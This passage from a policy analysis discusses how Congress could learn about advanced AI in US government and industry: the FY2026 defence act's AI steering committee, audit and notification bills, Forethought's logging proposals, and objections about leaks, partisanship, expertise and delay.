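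Section 1535 of the FY2026 defence act, which is already law, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon to shape its strategy for advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which has to consider systems that approach or match human abilities in all areas. It must report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

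This report could tell legislators what the Pentagon expects from AI, but the law doesn't require it to list what developers have told the Pentagon. It may also lack detail. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, noted that the steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. By the end of June they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and they thought steady interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the work going.

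The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but it defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues worried that the most powerful models might have very few users. A model available only to three people in one office would fall well below the cutoff.

The proposals in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research institute Forethought, would also cover small groups. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. If the adviser's deputies asked a model how to outmanoeuvre the Senate, a committee could find out without a whistleblower. Companies often can't do this monitoring themselves,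 because government contracts may forbid them to keep any data. Forethought also wants GAO to audit AI in the security agencies, and whistleblowers there to have a clearer right to talk to Congress. These are ideas rather than bills, and the logs would not record in-person conversations.

| Text | Who would learn what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Commerce testing centre tests models before release; the public reads redacted reports | A company's proposal |
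| Great American AI Act | Auditors examine four developers twice a year | A draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors examine the largest developers, which also report serious incidents | Introduced in July; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| Senate intelligence bill, section 705 | Both intelligence committees learn of agencies' planned novel uses | Approved in committee in May; a final defence bill with an intelligence act came out on 8 December |
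| 2026 defence act, section 1535 | The defence committees learn the Pentagon's plans for advanced AI | Law; report due 31 January 2027 |
| Forethought's ideas | Courts or committees get automatic warnings about agencies' use of AI | Not yet a bill |

### Leaks, party politics, expertise and delay

Officials who dislike these designs usually mention the risk of leaks first. Telling a committee about a model normally adds little to that risk when hundreds of employees already know about it. The objection is stronger for an unfixed software flaw, because one careless sentence could help an attacker. Officials could reasonably tell the committee immediately that the flaw exists and what damage it would likely cause, then share the technical details after it is fixed.

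The risk of partisan use is harder to dismiss. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that senators approved the bill 14 to 3 but rejected Ron Wyden's amendment on whistleblowers 9 to 8, with every Republican against it. Wyden also tried to amend the classified part of the bill. The Republican majority ruled that he had missed a deadline, although he wrote that he had submitted his amendments five days before the meeting. He and Martin Heinrich said publicly that they had "deep concerns" about certain secret activities, but they couldn't say what those were.

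This is what Sagar would expect, and it means that telling only a committee's chair isn't enough. A chair from the president's party could withhold the information, while a chair from the other party might save it for an election. Telling the senior member from each party at the same time makes each a witness to what the other was told. Either could still use the information politically, but the adviser could also do that, and without a witness.

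Congress also lacks technical expertise, partly because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Forethought suggests bringing the office back and placing more technical fellows with members. Khan estimates that there are only about five frontier developers, so a small team could follow them all, although Congress would struggle to match the salaries those companies pay. Borrowing staff from the Commerce testing centre would be cheaper, but those staff might informally report to the White House while helping Congress check it.

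Delay is a fair complaint about section 709, since developers release new models several times a year and 90 days is a long wait for a licence. Simultaneous notice adds little delay, because it only requires sending a second copy. The NSA could start changing the military's encryption that afternoon, even if no senator had read the notice yet.
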